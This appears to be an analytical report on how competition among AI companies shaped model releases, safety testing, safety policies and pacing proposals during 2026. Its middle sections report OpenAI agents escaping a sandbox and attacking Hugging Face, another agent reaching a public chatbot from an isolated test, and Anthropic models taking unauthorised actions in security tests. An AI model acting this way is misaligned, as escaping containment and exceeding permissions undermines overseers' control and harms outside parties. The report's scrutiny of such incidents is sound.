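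Staff at AI companies are better placed to see how competition affects decisions, but those who choose to speak publicly may not be representative. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories of a July 2026 letter cited "intense competitive pressure". In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher resigning from Anthropic had described its staff as "locked in a race to get there first". The researcher said they understood the risks but believed that no rival would act as responsibly. An anonymous survey of staff at several companies could show how common that belief is and, if it asked about specific releases, whether the belief had changed what they did.

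## Company decisions on release and safety under competition

AI companies seldom explain what they argued about before a release, so much of the evidence on how rivals affect safety comes from leaks, policy documents and a few unusually frank remarks. That evidence is mixed. Companies have hurried releases and loosened safety promises when rivals were close, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some important work for weeks.

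### How often new models appear

The table gives the time between model generations, based on the companies' own announcements. A model counts as a new generation when the whole number in its name changes.

| Company | Generations | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 29 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3 (March 2024) | 8 |
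| Anthropic | Claude 3 to Claude 4 (May 2025) | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 13 |
| Google | Gemini 1 (December 2023) to Gemini 2 (December 2024) | 12 |
| Google | Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 (November 2025) | 11 |
| Google | Gemini 3 to Gemini 4 (by October 2026) | About 11 |

Only OpenAI has clearly shortened the time between model generations, and its first interval is misleadingly long because it released its early reasoning models, o1 and o3, under separate names. All three companies now take about a year between generations.

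Updates within a generation now arrive much more often. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released six leading models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3), or about one every four months. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6, it released versions 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, or about one every two months. Anthropic's interval also fell from almost four months to about two. These counts leave out small and specialised models.

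Competition is one possible cause of these frequent updates. Another is that developers can now improve a model without repeating its main training run. Frequent updates leave less time to test each one. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release three more models in the 218 days it held GPT-4 before releasing it.

### Releases that rivals may have hurried

The best-known case is GPT-5.2. Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later, The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, telling them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponing work on advertising, shopping and health products. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1.

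Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the company had worked on the model for many months, and that the code red had helped but was not why it came out that week. The Journal's unnamed sources said executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve it. If they were right, competition probably affected the release date. But wanting time to improve a model is different from wanting more safety tests, and these reports did not say OpenAI had skipped any.

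In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, which fell the day before Google's annual conference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test OpenAI's o3, whereas GPT-4's testers had up to six months. One GPT-4 tester said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure for the shorter testing time. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. METR, which also tested o3 before its release, wrote that it had done its testing in a relatively short time.

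There is good evidence that testing periods have become shorter, but the explanation for this comes mainly from anonymous sources. The effect on safety is unknown. Automated tests can cover more in a day than human testers can, but they may miss a problem that people would find only after weeks of use.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a document that includes safety results, about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had carried out safety tests. People were using the model before outsiders could read the results, but the delay is weak evidence that Google had skipped a test.

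### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI publishes its main safety commitments in its Preparedness Framework. A clause added in April 2025 lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

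The clause has a reasonable basis, because restricting a model prevents little harm if anyone can already download a similar one that helps with the same kind of attack. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, and it would benefit commercially from deciding that they are. Fast followers also make the clause more likely to matter, because with a shorter catch-up lag, a less careful company will have the same capability sooner.

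In its original 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures had not kept up with its models' abilities. An October 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without similar safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises regular risk reports and a public safety plan, but the policy includes some of the stricter protections only as recommendations for the industry.

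According to the policy, if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the change was a U-turn.

This is the clearest evidence that rivalry weakened a safety commitment, because a senior executive cited rivalry as a reason. It does not show that Anthropic later trained a model the old policy would have forbidden.

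TIME also reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Whether it delays therefore depends on how long rivals take to catch up, because a developer whose rivals are level with it would rarely meet the first condition, however dangerous its models became.

### Restricted access to Mythos

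In April 2026, two months after changing its policy, Anthropic did hold back Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, offering it only to selected partners. In June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, built on the same underlying model. That month the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's too, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

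Anthropic has not published what the restriction cost, but its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter. The company was also short of compute, so it might have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone even without the restriction.

*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, now releases some models to selected partners first. OpenAI may have imitated Anthropic, or it may have faced the same danger and responded in the same way.

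Followers limit how long such a restriction protects anyone. If the lag of six to seven months in hacking ability applies to Mythos Preview, the public should be able to download an equivalent model by about the end of 2026. Restricted access therefore gives the partners perhaps half a year to find and fix weaknesses in their software.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and that hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks from late July, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

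At about the same time, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (7 August) that OpenAI was slowing work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for caution.

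On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework required stronger safeguards for such a model, so a published commitment seems to have affected what the company did.

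The commitment did not delay the model's release for long. Astra was on sale by 11 September, no more than ten days after OpenAI announced its conclusion. OpenAI had been working on safeguards since at least early August, so that period was only the last part of the process. Still, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company was ready to release the model or rushed.

On 20 September, an agent in a supposedly isolated OpenAI test found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused again, halting all use of its most capable models while it fixed the gap. Its later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, says the pause ended on 1 October. Kahn notes that the new escape suggests the improvements after the first one were insufficient.

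The pauses lasted about 25 days in total and did little visible damage to OpenAI's position. The company shared the top of Epoch AI's index in October, and its third-quarter revenue rose sharply. OpenAI was short of compute in September. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan because demand for Astra was so high. If OpenAI could move idle research chips to paying customers, the second pause would have harmed it less than the same pause when demand was lower.

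Anthropic had argued that a developer that followed its safeguards would have no immediate need to pause. On 1 September it disclosed that it had paused some of its own work after its models took unauthorised actions in security tests. It had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they had to meet set security goals before returning. Most of the paused work had resumed by the time of the announcement.

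Anthropic paused after OpenAI did, but each company was responding to incidents involving its own models, so either might have paused without the other. These pauses also provide little evidence about whether a developer will hold back before anything goes wrong.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision in November comes closer to that test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

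At the same time, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, were not yet good enough. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling such delays "costly". Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into better ones.

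By then Anthropic alone led Epoch AI's index, so the delay fits the condition TIME had described in February. However, Amodei gave a higher safety standard as the reason, not the size of the lead.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic's closest rival is two months behind and continues at full speed, the delay would use up about two-thirds of Anthropic's lead. Anthropic would lose less of its lead if it can make progress in other ways during the delay, and it has not stopped its other research.

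One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training. If so, the delay would be part of a normal cycle. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Another commenter pointed to these moves as a further sacrifice. The moves are harder to dismiss as scheduling, because those staff can't build models while doing other work.

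Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which would be worth about $105 billion at the company's IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion. The announcement may not have caused the rise, since rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But the rise does not support the idea that shareholders immediately punish a developer for waiting.

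AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that leaders of the biggest AI companies, including Amodei, all called for rules on the same day. OpenAI's leaders said developers should prove that their safety measures work before building more capable systems. A company gives up much less by supporting a future rule than by stopping a training run, and it is too early to know whether any rival will match Anthropic's delay.

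### How much time the delays gain

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated how long Anthropic's measures would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week delay would postpone them by two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay's length. The estimate is so low because Anthropic continues its other research during the delay. Lifland thinks it may be slightly too low.

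The rule against using new models for research would matter more if Anthropic followed it. The table also shows the effect of the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require. The last column comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
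|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

A 60-day wait can cause more than 60 days of delay because it applies again to every new model. The total delay is less than the sum of the waits because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of results agree closely but are not independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

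If the estimates are roughly right, the measure that attracted the most attention has the least effect. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Gould and Bostock conclude that these proposals would provide far less time than that. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day promise so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

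Delays can still be useful even if they don't postpone anything by much. Six weeks of extra security work could prevent the theft of a model, which would immediately give a follower the leader's capability.

### Do good practices spread?

Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media.

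The order in which companies published safety policies is consistent with competition for staff having helped spread them. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. However, governments were asking for such policies at the same time. Britain requested them before its AI safety summit in November 2023, and at the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish them. Competition for staff may have contributed to the spread, but it can't explain all of it.

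SignalFire found that engineers were much more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than from Anthropic to OpenAI, but this is similarly inconclusive. Some may have wanted a more careful employer, and Anthropic was also offering shares that could become very valuable.

Looser practices can spread in the same way, because a company that weakens a commitment in response to competitors gives them another reason to weaken theirs. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy and OpenAI's April 2025 policy both allowed the company to loosen its own safeguards if a rival was less careful.

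Amodei also concedes that, although the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects on this basis that Anthropic encourages others both to copy its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence. This is a bad trade if those practices are still far from adequate, as he believes. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, and Amodei accepts that this would weaken the effect but not eliminate it.

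The argument that companies will copy a rival's safety practices is most convincing for practices that are easy to adopt or help a company commercially, such as publishing a policy or attracting careful researchers. There is much less evidence that a company will delay a release because a rival has. The company gains from the rival's delay whether or not it also delays, since the rival's lead shrinks.

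### Attempts to slow everyone down

This is why many people in the industry want an agreement or a law. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter that cited "intense competitive pressure". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. On 9 September, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also thought developers might need to slow down. At a staff meeting that week, Altman discussed a voluntary pause by OpenAI and its rivals.

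Amodei published a plan on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It has three steps:

1. Each developer gives independent evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

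The first step makes the others possible, because a company can't trust an agreement without knowing whether its rivals are keeping to it. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone and has since let in METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis had publicly supported the plan by that evening. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. OpenAI said in an October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, that pacing needed both collective action by developers and government measures that change their incentives.

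The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September and, according to Amodei, advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. But it doesn't limit speed, the measure that would protect a careful developer from a faster one.

Amodei's November essay goes further and outlines a law that would require developers to assess the risks of each new frontier model, allow outside tests and admit evaluators. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would also make the waiting period of 60 to 90 days compulsory, and a government agency could extend it.

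Lifland supports most of this but thinks it relies too heavily on judging whether a particular model is safe, which nobody can yet do well. The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the compute that companies use for AI research. Amodei is open to that but favours blocking unsafe models, because that rewards companies for making their models safer.

They also disagree about China. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and thinks export controls can help protect that lead while Americans take reasonable precautions. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the lead, and so requires an international agreement. The short time Chinese developers need to catch up limits what an American law could achieve alone. But if they depend partly on copying American models,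 slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too.

Competitors that coordinate without a new law face a legal risk, because American antitrust law generally lets a company decide on its own to produce less but can punish competitors that agree to do so. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

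Public statements alone may not prove an agreement, because several executives can reach the same opinion independently. But the suit gives companies a reason to be vague about their plans, whereas an effective agreement would need exact dates and limits. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

### The charge of self-interest

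David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape their industry's rules for their own benefit. In September, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rely on product liability rather than government approval, so that companies pay for the harm they cause. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

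In *The Real AI Fight* (2023), the writer Cory Doctorow argued that people who fear superintelligence and people who welcome it both overestimate AI's power, and that their quarrel distracts from the harm AI already does. On this view, an AI company that warns its product could end the world is also advertising the product as powerful enough to be worth buying.

Anthropic could gain from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for one. Safety rules can also favour large companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up with annual sales of $100 million.

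Other parts of the plan are harder to explain as self-interest. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and says that obeying it should not shield a company from liability. An established company seeking protection would usually want a single national law that overrides stricter state laws and gives it immunity from lawsuits if it complies. Amodei's rules are also aimed at frontier developers, so a small start-up might not have to follow them.

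The effect of the waiting period would depend on its wording. Amodei would apply it to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". If that means more capable than any company's earlier models, the leader would have to wait while followers caught up. If it means more capable than the same company's last model, every company would wait and the leader would stay ahead. Anthropic would gain much more from the second version.

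Sacks's suggestion that the companies slow down on their own is a fair test of their sincerity, and Anthropic has since passed a small part of that test. It is weaker as a policy, because rivals could still cause a catastrophe, and liability does little to prevent damage too large for a company to pay for. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability.

Doctorow's argument explains why a company might exaggerate, but it fits some of the events of 2026 poorly. OpenAI's agents did attack another company, and companies do not normally move more than 100 people away from building the product just for publicity.

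A company's motives matter less if someone else writes the rules. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticises Trump for saying that AI needs no regulation, but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design that regulation. Lawmakers would still need facts that only the companies have, such as when a training run was due to start and which tests a model failed. Evaluators who reported directly to the government could supply those facts.
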